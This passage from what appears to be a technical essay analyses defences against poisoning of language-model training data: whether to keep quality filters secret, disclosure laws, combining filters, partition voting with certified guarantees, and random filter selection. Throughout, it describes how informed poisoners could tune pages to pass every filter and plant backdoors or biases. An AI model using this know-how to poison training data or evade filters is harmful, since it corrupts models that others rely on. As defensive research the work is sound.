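Ghalme and colleagues' general result depends on the applicants whose outcome changes when the lender hides the rule. They proved that all of these applicants go from acceptance to rejection. Nobody gets a loan because of secrecy, since anyone who can reach the bar by guessing could also have reached it by knowing. Let Q be the share of all applicants who lose a loan this way and deserved one, and U the share who lose a loan and did not deserve one. Then

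price of opacity = Q − U.

Every applicant counted in U would have been one of the lender's mistakes under a public rule, so U cannot be larger than err(f, f). Secrecy therefore certainly hurts the lender if Q + U is more than twice err(f, f). It may also hurt the lender below that level, depending on who the rejected applicants are.

The team tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform, by simulating how applicants would respond if each guessed the rule from a sample of other people's results. Secrecy raised the lender's error by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small and by about 4 points when each applicant saw 4,096 results. With small samples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants whom a public rule would have accepted. In another simulation, secrecy lowered the error and continued to do so as the applicants'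 guesses improved, so openness is not always better.

### Whether web authors pay this price

Nobody appears to have applied this result to training data, so what follows is inference. The harm to the lender comes from Q, the deserving applicants who respond to the rule and misjudge it. Most honest web authors do not respond to filters. The amateur baker writes the same article on bread ovens whether a developer publishes its filter or hides it, so the filter makes the same decision about the article.

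If no honest author responds to the filter, Q is zero and the price of opacity is −U. Secrecy then either reduces the developer's error or leaves it unchanged, and every page that secrecy keeps out is poison. Developers would therefore have a mild reason to keep their filters secret, even though the same model supports openness for lenders.

Training-data filters also differ from the lender's rule in how developers set them. The lender raises its threshold because it expects everyone to game the rule, so honest applicants have to make an effort too. Developers generally set a quality threshold by testing which pages make a better model, and ordinary good pages pass without any effort from their authors. If a developer raised the threshold to offset gaming, it would lose some pages by honest authors even if it announced the change, because those authors wouldn't notice.

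Some honest people write for filters, or may start to. A company that sells fine-tuning data wants its customers to accept the data, and a software firm may want models to know its documentation. If such people misjudge a secret rule, they could make good text worse. A simulated applicant in the loan study made a similar mistake. She would have received a loan with her true details, but she changed them and was refused. Q grows with the number of honest authors who write for filters.

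The price of opacity is also an awkward measure for this problem because it counts every mistake equally. If an attacker planted 250 documents among billions, the filter's error rate would barely change whether it caught all of them or none. A developer worried about poisoning needs to know whether enough poisoned documents get through to change the trained model. Secrecy can only help on that measure too under the theoretical model used here, but that model leaves out the faults that outsiders would have found and the developer would have repaired.

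### Revealing part of the rule

Lenders and developers can also disclose some facts and withhold others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this choice. Applicants start with beliefs about which rules are likely, and the decision-maker may truthfully exclude some of those rules. Applicants then update their beliefs and choose the change that maximizes their chance of passing minus the cost of the change.

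One of their examples shows that partial disclosure can work better than full disclosure or full secrecy. Applicants believe the cutoff is 0.1 with probability 20%, 0.5 with probability 10%, or 0.7 with probability 70%. Passing adds 1 to an applicant's payoff, and raising a score by some amount subtracts that amount. Applicants deserve to pass if their true score is at least 0.3. Suppose the real cutoff is 0.5 and an undeserving applicant starts at 0.

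| What the applicant learns | Best score to aim for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The exact cutoff | 0.5 | Passes |
| Nothing | 0.7 | Passes |
| The cutoff is not 0.7 | 0.1 | Fails |

With no information, the applicant aims for 0.7 to be safe, for a net gain of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. After learning that 0.7 is wrong, the applicant thinks 0.1 has a two-thirds chance of being right. Aiming for 0.1 has an expected gain of 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, compared with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the safer choice of 0.5, so the applicant aims for 0.1 and fails. A deserving applicant who starts at 0.4 still passes, because reaching 0.5 takes only a small extra step.

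A developer could not easily use this against poisoners. It would have to know what the poisoners believe, and Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best disclosure is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, even when each rule is a single cutoff. Efficient methods exist for the case where applicants consider every candidate rule equally likely. But a poisoner, unlike the applicants in the model, can also post pages at several scores.

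Two of the paper's other results, which also assume a single cutoff, are more useful here. Silence never lets in more undeserving applicants than full disclosure does, and full disclosure turns away the fewest deserving ones. A lender has to weigh these advantages against each other. For a developer concerned about poison, the first matters more, since few honest authors respond to either policy.

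In the other result, applicants think the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere within some range. If the range is wider than the largest change they would be willing to make, nobody changes anything, because each small step takes more effort than the added chance of passing is worth. If the range is narrower, everyone close enough aims for the top of it and passes. Hiding the cutoff therefore deters people for whom passing is worth little compared with the effort. A poisoner with a language model can rewrite pages with very little effort and would probably aim for the top of the range, if a score that high was within reach.

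### What official bodies advise and require

In the July 2026 version of its catalogue, MITRE advises organisations to limit what they publish about the technology behind their AI products, including data, algorithms and models used in production or similar to those in production, because attackers use such details to build realistic copies of a system. A separate entry recommends removing poison from training data but gives no advice on whether to hide the filter. It is reasonable to apply the general advice to filters, but MITRE offers no evidence that hiding a filter keeps poison out.

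Other MITRE entries fit better with Kerckhoffs's principle. MITRE recommends limiting how often users can query an AI service, but warns that this may not stop an attacker who has an offline copy. Anyone who downloads a public filter has such a copy. For methods that clean a model's inputs, MITRE recommends tests against adversaries who take the cleaning into account. A developer who followed all of this advice would keep the filter secret and also test it against people who know how it works.

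The 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning distinguishes attackers with full, partial and almost no knowledge of a system. It includes cleaning of training data among the defences against poisoning. A developer could report a filter's recall against each of these three kinds of attacker. The gap between the figures would show how much the filter depends on secrecy.

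In practice, whether developers publish their filters depends mostly on what they sell or give away. The teams behind OLMo, DCLM and FineWeb release datasets and the tools to rebuild them, so they could hardly keep their filters secret. Developers of closed models usually describe their filters in a sentence or two. For example, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions deduplication and classification among the company's data-cleaning methods but doesn't describe the classifiers.

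Disclosure laws have not changed this much. California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) on 28 September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Developers of generative AI systems must publish documentation about their training data, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The law requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on it.

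Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* exempts systems built solely for security and integrity, for flying aircraft, or for national defence, so general chatbots have to comply. On a plain reading, a developer could comply by writing that it removed duplicates and low-quality pages to improve the model. Poisoners and researchers would both learn almost nothing from that description.

The law has no exemption for trade secrets, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, considers this a possible constitutional problem. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, objected that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, while OpenAI and Anthropic published their documentation. The dispute is about commercial secrecy, since a competitor might want to know which sources a developer used even if that information were useless for getting past its filters.

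The European Union requires AI developers to give regulators more detail about their filters than they must give the public. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's 2025 template for this summary asks for a general description of how they removed illegal content, but not for a classifier or a threshold. Providers must also keep fuller technical documentation, including how they cleaned and filtered their data, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The public summary must also name the web domains that supplied the most scraped data. This may help poisoners more than the description of filtering, because they could use the names to choose where to post, whatever the filter is.

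### Publishing less, later or to fewer people

Between full publication and silence, developers have several options.

| Option | What the poisoner lacks | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method, withhold weights and threshold | Exact scores and the cutoff | The reasoning, and copies of the filter |
| Publish everything after collecting the data | Any knowledge while posting | Everything, but late |
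| Give access to auditors | Everything, unless it leaks | Only what the auditors report |
| Release to registered users | Anonymity | Everything, if they register |

Withholding a filter but publishing its method protects less than it appears to if the training examples are also public, because anyone can then train a close copy. Describing the type of classifier but keeping those examples private would give away less. Outsiders could still criticise the approach, but they could not measure what the filter accepts.

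An argument based on timing fits how training works better. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher only had to hold for three or four hours, because wartime orders soon lose their value. He replied that some messages stay sensitive for longer, and that a broken key exposes every later message sent with it. For any one model, a filter only has to stay secret until the developer has collected the training data. After that, nobody can tailor new pages to get into that data, so publishing the filter doesn't help poisoners target that model.

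Kerckhoffs's second point still applies if the developer uses the same filter, or a similar one, for the next model. Late publication works best for developers who change their filters substantially between models, and they would have to publish while researchers still care about the results.

A public filter is as safe from deliberate tuning as a secret one for pages archived before its release. For example, nobody could have used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to tune a page that Common Crawl archived before Penedo and colleagues released the classifier in 2024. Developers could also compare similar pages from before and after the release. A new cluster of pages just above the threshold would be a reason to suspect tuning, although a general rise in scores would not, since the spread of AI-written text could explain it.

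Auditors who know how a filter works could attack it and publish its recall without publishing the filter. This would address the concern that no outsider has tested the filter, if the auditors were skilled at designing poison and free to report bad results. It would do little for researchers who need to reproduce a dataset. Each additional auditor could also leak the details, so a developer would benefit from using a few good auditors and changing the filter afterwards.

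Registration is a weaker safeguard. MITRE notes that an organisation that hosts its own files can learn something about who downloaded them. This might help an investigation after an attack, but a poisoner could register under a false name, and one registered user could share the filter with others.

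## Combining several filters

Few of the filters described so far hold up well against a poisoner who knows how they work. A developer might use several at once and hope that each catches poison the others miss. How well this works depends on how the developer combines the filters' decisions and on whether the filters make the same mistakes.

### Three rules and their arithmetic

A developer who combines several filters can keep a document if all of them accept it, if any of them does, or if most of them do. Suppose each of three filters accepts 10% of poisoned documents and 90% of clean ones, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three accept a poisoned document is 0.1³ = 0.001. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the chance that at least two do is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. For a clean document, the corresponding chances are 0.729, 0.999 and 0.972.

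| Keep a document if | Poison kept, independent errors | Clean data kept, independent errors | Poison kept, identical errors | Clean data kept, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 0.1% | 72.9% | 10% | 90% |
| Any accepts | 27.1% | 99.9% | 10% | 90% |
| Most accept | 2.8% | 97.2% | 10% | 90% |

If the filters' errors are independent, the majority rule removes more poison than a single filter and discards less clean data. The "all" rule removes far more poison but discards over a quarter of the clean data. If the three filters always make the same mistakes, the extra two add nothing under any rule.

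Real filters fall in between, and even a little overlap in what they miss makes the "all" rule much less effective. Suppose 5% of the poison has a style that every filter accepts, and the filters judge the rest independently. Each filter still passes 10% of the poison overall, but the "all" rule now passes 5.0%, fifty times as much as before. If poisoners can see what gets through, they will copy that style.

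### How an attacker makes the errors agree

The 0.1% figure applies to poison that nobody has tested against the filters. An attacker who has copies of all three can privately test drafts until one passes them all, which takes about 1,000 drafts. Getting past one filter at a time, and keeping each change that works, is much quicker. If one attempt in ten succeeds against each filter, and no change undoes an earlier one, the attacker needs about 30 attempts. Either way, everything the attacker posts passes every filter, so the filters all make the same errors on that poison.

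To an informed attacker, three filters under the "all" rule amount to one stricter filter. A document passes if its worst result, measured against each filter's threshold, is good enough, so the attacker has a single number to improve. The combination is much harder to beat only if changes that help a document pass one filter make another more likely to reject it. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this with tarpit pages, where shorter paragraphs helped slightly in DCLM's pipeline and left the pages with almost no chance of passing FineWeb's. But many ordinary pages pass both pipelines, and an attacker could imitate those.

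### An "any" rule in practice

Developers often combine quality classifiers to admit more documents than a single classifier would. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia built because FineWeb-Edu and DCLM each discard about 90% of their source data. The team compared the two classifiers on one Common Crawl snapshot. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, both chose only 10.1%. Each classifier's top 1,000 web domains, ranked by the number of high-quality pages they supplied, had only 368 domains in common.

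The final combination uses the DCLM classifier and two that Nvidia trained on other models' ratings of educational value. It leaves out the FineWeb-Edu classifier for licensing reasons. Each classifier ranks all the documents and sorts them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers, so it reaches the top group if any one classifier puts it in the top 5%.

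The top group would hold 5% of the documents if the three classifiers always agreed, and 14.3% if they ranked documents independently. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often disagree, although the comparison is rough because long documents have more tokens. In a separate test, each classifier alone rated between 9% and 14% of the data high quality, and combining them raised the share to 25%. Models trained on the combined selection also did slightly better on benchmarks.

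Under the "any" rule, a poisoner needs a high score only on the easiest classifier. For example, most of the exam questions that Godey and colleagues planted would probably reach the top group on the DCLM classifier's score alone. All three classifiers are public, so the poisoner can test drafts on each of them. Nvidia's two are the ones whose average scores rose when Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote pages in the style of Wikipedia.

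A high score also lets a page skip other filters in Nvidia's pipeline. Su and colleagues found that rule-based filters and a test for improbable wording together removed 18.1% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying them to high-quality pages. This didn't hurt benchmark scores, but it means that a page that scores well enough isn't checked by crude rules like the one that stopped most of Poison Fountain's text in DCLM's pipeline.

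The team also had a language model rewrite high-quality pages in five ways, for example as questions with answers, and did not check the results for accuracy. A false claim on one high-scoring page could therefore reach the model being trained in six versions.

Requiring all quality classifiers to accept a page, instead of any one of them, would discard a lot of data. If a developer required both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to accept a page, it would keep only about a tenth of the pages that at least one of them accepts. A more sensible design would admit a page if any quality classifier rates it highly, then remove it if any poison detector flags it. The detectors' false positives would still add up, so the developer could use only a few detectors.

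### Weak defences used together

The best-known test of combined defences against an informed attacker concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that an already trained model misclassifies them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three published detectors under the "all" rule, accepting an image only if none of them flagged it. Their attack treated the highest of the three detectors' scores as a single score to keep low.

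The attack fooled the network and all three detectors. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this took an average distortion of 0.18, 60% more than the 0.11 needed to fool an undefended network, but people still couldn't see the change. He et al. then built images to fool one detector at a time and checked whether they also fooled the others.

| Images built to fool | Fooled the image classifier | Fooled the inner-layer classifier | Fooled the density test |
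|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier that looks at the image | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| A classifier that looks at the network's inner layers | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| A test for unusual activations in the last hidden layer | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density test added almost nothing to either classifier, because images built to fool a classifier nearly always fooled the density test too. An attacker who began by fooling the density test would have had more work left to fool a classifier as well.

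He et al. also attacked two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other. The first compares a network's answer on an image with its answers on simplified copies. On handwritten digits, beating the whole defence took 23% more distortion than beating its strongest part, and on photographs it took less. The second uses many specialist classifiers, and beating them took 81% more distortion than beating an ordinary network.

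*ATHENA* (2020) argues for larger combinations. It found that no set of two or three image transformations worked against every kind of attack, but that many varied ones could compensate for one another's weaknesses. The results from He and colleagues' three detectors don't rule this out. A developer who filters text may struggle to find enough variety, though, because many filters that need little compute rely on the same word statistics, embedding models or language-model ratings.

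The image results also leave out much of a poisoner's problem, since altered text still has to teach the model something. Having to make an invisible change 60% larger hardly hampers an image attacker. Nobody knows how much an equivalent increase would hamper someone writing poisoned text.

### Newer tests on training data

Research on poisoned training data has mostly tested defences one at a time. Draganov and colleagues tested all 11 of theirs this way, but their figures put an upper limit on what some combinations could have caught. For the poison that favoured the United Kingdom, two word-frequency filters caught 5.1% and 5.4%, and two language-model judges caught 1.2% and 5.8%. Even if no two filters had caught the same answer, the four together would have removed only 17.5% of the poison. For the other three subjects, the limit was between 10% and 12%. All the data was poison, so whatever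 remained would have been poison too, and the attack would very probably have survived.

Adding a weak filter can also do harm. Furukawa and Oprea set their filters to flag 2% of the examples, and most versions of the filters found no poison. If one of those had been added under the "all" rule, the developer would have lost up to 2% of the data without removing any poison.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tests ensemble-based defences on the training data of malware detectors. The poison consisted of working programs that looked normal in the features the detectors use. Some defences weakened the attack on particular detectors, but none stopped it consistently.

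TraceGuard's high recall shows that combining signals can work well against attackers who don't try to evade the filter. But its five rankings share features, and Li and colleagues note that agreement among them is not a probability that an example is poisoned. Nobody appears to have combined several separate poison detectors for language-model training data and then let an attacker optimise against all of them.

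### Voting among models

Filters tend to fail together because they all read the same document. A developer can avoid this by splitting the training data, training a separate model on each part and letting the models vote, so that each poisoned document reaches only one voter. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee for classifiers:

1. Compute a number from each training example's content and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
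2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the most common answer.

The number in step 1 must depend only on the example itself, so that adding a document can't move any other document to a different part. Training must also be repeatable. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples and fixed the random seeds, so that training on an unchanged part of the data would produce exactly the same model.

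Adding one poisoned document then changes one part, one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has a votes and the runner-up has b, the leader still wins after r poisoned documents as long as

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2.

If 100 models vote 70 to 30, the result is guaranteed only if the number of poisoned documents, r, is less than 20. Nineteen poisoned documents can at worst make the vote 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule would then decide. Even a unanimous vote of k models can't guarantee safety against more than k/2 poisoned documents.

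The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the models, the data and the method of splitting. No filter described so far offers a comparable guarantee for text.

### Nineteen documents against 250

Nineteen poisoned documents is far fewer than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. To guarantee safety against 250, a developer would need more than 500 models even if they all agreed, and more than 1,250 if their votes split 70 to 30.

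The guarantee is probably too pessimistic for that attack, because it assumes one document is enough to corrupt a model, although even 100 were too few. If a model trained on one part of a dataset needs about as much poison as a model trained on all of it, an attacker would have to get about 250 documents into each of 21 parts, or 5,250 in total, to overturn a 70–30 vote. An attacker who knew how the developer split the data could adjust each document until it landed in the right part. If the developer kept the method secret, the attacker would need closer to 25,000 documents for a typical part to receive 250. Nobody has tested this on language models.

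Voting would do much less against Phantom Transfer, whose strength depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If 40% of a dataset is poisoned, a random split leaves each part about 40% poisoned, so every model learns the same bias and voting doesn't remove it.

Two papers disagree about whether the guarantee covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says it does if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) says that methods of this kind can't be used to reason about backdoors. They may disagree because the guarantee applies to one input at a time. A developer can count the votes on an input that contains a trigger, but without knowing the trigger, they can't promise in advance that every such input will be safe.

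### What voting costs

Each model trains on only a fraction of the data, so splitting the data among more models makes each one weaker. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the number of training images an attacker could add or delete with half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
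| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None (accuracy below half) |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

A model can learn to recognize digits from a few dozen examples, so a vote among thousands of models can be useful. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the guarantee, because the weaker models disagreed more.

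Language models need far more training data than any of these classifiers do. If a developer divided the 2.6 trillion tokens used to train DCLM's 7-billion-parameter model among 1,250 models, each would get about 2 billion. That is enough for a model with about 100 million parameters, by the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues followed. Giving each model a full-sized dataset instead would require 1,250 times as much data. In either case, the developer would have to store all the models and run all of them to answer a question.

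Voting is also awkward for open-ended text, since two good answers rarely match word for word. According to *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), earlier language work that split the data and took votes covered only text classification. The paper presents what it calls the first guarantees for generated text, including instruction following and agents' use of tools.

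The method takes less compute for small classifiers, including the filters themselves. A developer could train 100 copies of a fastText filter on separate parts of its training examples, which would help if a poisoner had tampered with some of them. This training would not stop ordinary evasion, because all 100 copies would score the same document and would probably have learned similar features.

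### Random and overlapping parts

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by assigning each example to several models in a fixed pattern. Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on a random sample of the data. In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) worked out how much poisoned data several versions of bagging can withstand.

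The simplest case is an attacker who can only add examples. Let q be the chance that a sample contains any poison, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of models that would choose the leading answer and the runner-up if the data were clean. In the worst case, every model whose sample contains poison votes for the runner-up. The leader still wins if

(1 − q)p₁ > (1 − q)p₂ + q, or p₁ − p₂ > q/(1 − q).

Suppose an attacker adds 20 examples to a dataset of 50,000, and each model trains on a sample of 1,000. Then q is about 33%, and the leader needs a margin of about 49 percentage points, so a split of 75 to 25 would be just enough. But p₁ and p₂ are averages over all possible samples, and a developer can only estimate them by training a limited number of models. The guarantee therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike the one for fixed parts.

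### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on any defence, including filtering data and combining models. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get a particular answer right. They conjecture that, with a training set of N examples, no defence can withstand more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, if one example in every n is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain some poison.

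They proved this for three simplified classification problems, including one where the examples of each class form a round cluster. In the proof, the attacker makes the data look exactly like honest data from a slightly different world where a different answer is correct. A filter can't remove the poison because nothing in the data distinguishes it from what honest people in that world would have written.

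If the conjecture is true, voting over separate parts is close to the best possible defence. If a useful model needs at least n training examples, a developer can split N examples into about N/n parts, and the guarantee grows in proportion to the number of parts. To improve it, the developer needs models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this by training on automatically altered copies of each image, which doubled the number of poisoned examples the vote could withstand on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

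The conjecture also implies that obscure subjects are easier to poison than common ones. If a model must be trained on most of the web to answer a question about a little-known company, n is nearly as large as N, and a handful of poisoned pages could be enough. However, the attacker in the conjecture knows what clean data looks like and can delete examples as well as add them. A web poisoner can rarely delete other people's pages, so the limit may be less severe in practice.

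## Choosing filters at random

If a filter or combination of filters works the same way every time, a poisoner can test drafts against it in private. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024), which concerns images altered to fool a classifier, points out that such testing defeats even a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. It proposes having a large family of detectors and choosing one at random for each input.

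A developer could also choose training-data filters at random. How much this helps depends mainly on whether some poison passes all the filters, and on how often the developer chooses again.

### A coin toss between two filters

Suppose a developer has two filters, A and B, and poisoners can write in two styles. The poisoners know that style 1 always passes A and never passes B, and that style 2 does the opposite.

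If the developer always uses A, every poisoner writes in style 1 and all the poison passes. If the developer uses A with probability q and B otherwise, style 1 passes with probability q and style 2 with probability 1 − q. Poisoners will pick the style more likely to pass, so the pass rate is lowest when q is 1/2. Choosing the filter with a fair coin therefore cuts the pass rate from 100% to 50%, even if the poisoners know that the coin is fair. If the developer instead chose A 70% of the time, 70% of the poison would pass.

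Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. The poisoners also have a reason to mix, because if they all wrote in style 1, the developer could stop them all by switching to B. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) analyses a similar game with altered images and concludes that the attacker needs to randomise too.

Real filters are unlikely to mirror each other so neatly. Suppose the pass rates are these:

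| | Passes filter A | Passes filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Style 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Style 2 | 20% | 60% |

The best fixed choice is B, which lets through 60% of style 2. If the developer uses A with probability q, style 1 passes at a rate of 0.1 + 0.8q and style 2 at 0.6 − 0.4q. The two rates are equal, at 43%, when q is about 42%. Randomising still lowers the worst-case pass rate, but by 17 percentage points instead of 50.

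In the first example, a developer could stop all the poison by requiring documents to pass both filters, but this would discard every clean page that either one rejects. Flipping the coin keeps more clean data, since the share that survives is the average for the two filters. It also takes less computation because each document goes through only one filter.

### When one style passes both filters

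If a third style passes both A and B, all of it gets through whatever the odds, so the coin no longer protects the developer. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) points out that, with any number of classifiers, an attack is certain to succeed if the attacker can find an input that every classifier gets wrong.

The coin might still make poisoners submit more documents if each style 3 document affects the model less. Suppose an attack needs 250 accepted documents in style 1 or 400 in style 3. With the coin, style 1 takes 500 submissions on average, so the poisoner switches to style 3 and submits 400, which is 150 more than without the coin. If style 3 needed more than 500 accepted documents, the poisoner would stay with style 1.

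Finding such a style may be easy. In the single Common Crawl snapshot that Su and colleagues examined, more than a million pages did well on both the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, even though the two disagree widely and so would be good candidates for choosing between at random. A poisoner could imitate any of those pages. In fine-tuning, for example, the Phantom Transfer poison of Draganov and colleagues survived every defence they tried.

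### What the developer draws

The developer can pick at random one of several trained models, as in the coin example, or a subset of the features that a model uses. The developer can also keep one model and pick its threshold at random. If a developer picked the threshold uniformly at random between 2 and 4 on FineWeb-Edu's scale, a page that scored 3 would pass half the time and a page that scored 4 would always pass. Poisoners would have to either accept a lower chance of passing or rewrite their pages more heavily, which might weaken the poison.

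*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý et al., 2014) studied random thresholds for network intrusion detection. It found that they would force a rational attacker to use less efficient attacks, which substantially lowered the defender's expected costs. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) used a game-theoretic model to derive a classifier that also amounts to choosing a threshold at random.

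A developer could also randomly choose which documents get a check that is too expensive to run on all of them. If a language-model judge that detects half of all poisoned documents were run on a random 1% of the dataset, it would have a 71% chance of catching at least one of 250 poisoned documents. But in a dataset of a billion documents, a false positive rate of 1% would also produce about 100,000 false alarms, and the developer would have trouble telling them apart from a real detection.

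### One draw per document or one per training run

How often the developer draws a filter matters as much as which filter it draws. Suppose again that an attack needs 250 accepted documents, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. The table gives the chance that at least 250 documents are accepted when each style passes only one of the two filters and a fair coin decides which filter is used.

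| What the poisoner submits | One draw per document | One draw per training run |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in style 1 | Practically 0% | 50% |
| 500 documents in style 1 | 52% | 50% |
| 600 documents in style 1 | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| 250 documents in each style | 52% | 100% |

If the filter is drawn separately for each document, about half of the poison survives, so the poisoner has to submit roughly twice as many documents. On average, 500 submissions are enough, and about 555 would give a 99% chance of success.

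If one filter is drawn for the whole run, 250 submissions in one style either all pass or all fail. Sending more in that style doesn't help, because the same filter checks them all. But a poisoner who knows both styles can submit 250 documents in each, and one set will pass whichever filter is drawn. This takes 500 documents, as many as a per-document draw requires on average, and removes the risk of failure.

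Drawing filters at random for each document therefore works better against poisoners who can't produce many pages, while drawing them once per training run works better against those who know only one way past the filters. The developer could also draw once per website. A poisoner who owned a single site would then face the same all-or-nothing odds as with a draw for each run, while one who commented on thousands of sites would face nearly the same odds as with a draw for each document.

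Another drawback of drawing a filter once per run is that the developer has to train some models entirely on data from the weaker filter. If the developer draws for each document instead, every model trains on a mixture of data from the filters.

### Drawing after the crawl is frozen

These odds hold only if poisoners write their pages without knowing the result of the draw. A developer can guarantee this by storing a fixed copy of every page it might use and then making the draw. Even if the result leaks, nobody can change the stored pages. If the developer drew first and crawled later, a leak would let poisoners write pages designed to pass the chosen filter.

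The developer could make the filtering repeatable by calculating each document's draw from its text and a secret key, a long random number chosen after the crawl. Such a filter comes closer than most to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, since everything except the key could be public.

Choosing a filter at random after the data has been poisoned doesn't stop poisoners from preparing for every possible choice. For example, *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned image datasets, compares training images with a small set of examples that people have checked and labelled as clean or poisoned. The developer chooses those examples after the poisoning, so even an attacker with a copy of the model that measures similarity can't know which ones to avoid. But the attacker can still try to make the poison resemble clean images in general, or to make each poisoned image unlike the others. The paper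 discusses such attackers but leaves testing against them to future work.

### What repeated releases give away

If a developer reuses its key and publishes its filtered data, poisoners can see which pages passed and may be able to work out part of the random draw. Using a new key for each model prevents this, because poisoners can't learn anything about new draws from old ones. They can still see from the published datasets which styles pass most often.

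With one fresh draw per run, a page in style 1 has only a 3% chance of surviving five releases in a row, while a page in style 3 always survives. With a draw for each document, a single release is enough to tell the styles apart, because about half of the style 1 pages are missing and all of the style 3 pages remain. Random choice slows poisoners down, but if they copy what survived, the ratio of style 3 to the other styles doubles with each release. Starting from 10% of submissions, style 3 would reach 64% after four releases.

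Power grid operators can use a comparable defense, deliberately changing a grid's settings to expose attackers who feed it false measurements. In the simulations in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), detection declined as the attacker collected more past measurements, even though the defender kept varying the settings. How fast it declined depended on how the defender chose the settings.

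If a filter is drawn at random for each document, the published data doesn't show which filter judged which page, information a poisoner could use. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes a defence that relies on similar uncertainty. A company marks each piece of generated text with one of several secret keys, chosen at random, so that forgers can't easily tell which pieces share a key. The defence held up against a model trained to imitate the marked text. Even when the forger had examples labelled by key, mistakes in sorting the remaining text seem to have limited the forgeries. But a poisoner who only wants a style that passes every filter doesn't need to sort the pages by filter.

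### When theory favours a coin toss

Vorobeychik and Li worked out the best odds for a defender with two classifiers. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be their error rates, where the second is at least as accurate as the first, and let Δ be the share of items on which they disagree. The defender uses the first with probability p. An attacker who has seen unlimited decisions and imitates them with a single classifier will still be wrong about a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of items. If the defender gives weight β to this confusion and 1 − β to its own accuracy, it should choose p to maximise

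βΔ × min(p, 1 − p) − (1 − β)(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂).

Between p = 0 and p = 1/2 this expression rises or falls at a constant rate, so the best choice is at one end. The defender should either toss a fair coin or always use the more accurate classifier. The coin is better if

βΔ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂).

For example, if the classifiers have error rates of 8% and 5% and disagree on 10% of items, choosing by coin flip is better once β exceeds about 23%.

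Vorobeychik and Li then modelled attacks directly. In a targeted attack, the attacker designs an item to get past one classifier, and the item also gets past the other with probability 1 − Δ. Choosing between the two classifiers with a fair coin is always the best defence here, but it only lowers the attacker's success rate from 100% to 1 − Δ/2. With 10% disagreement (Δ = 0.1), that is 95%. Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, so choosing at random helps less as the filters improve.

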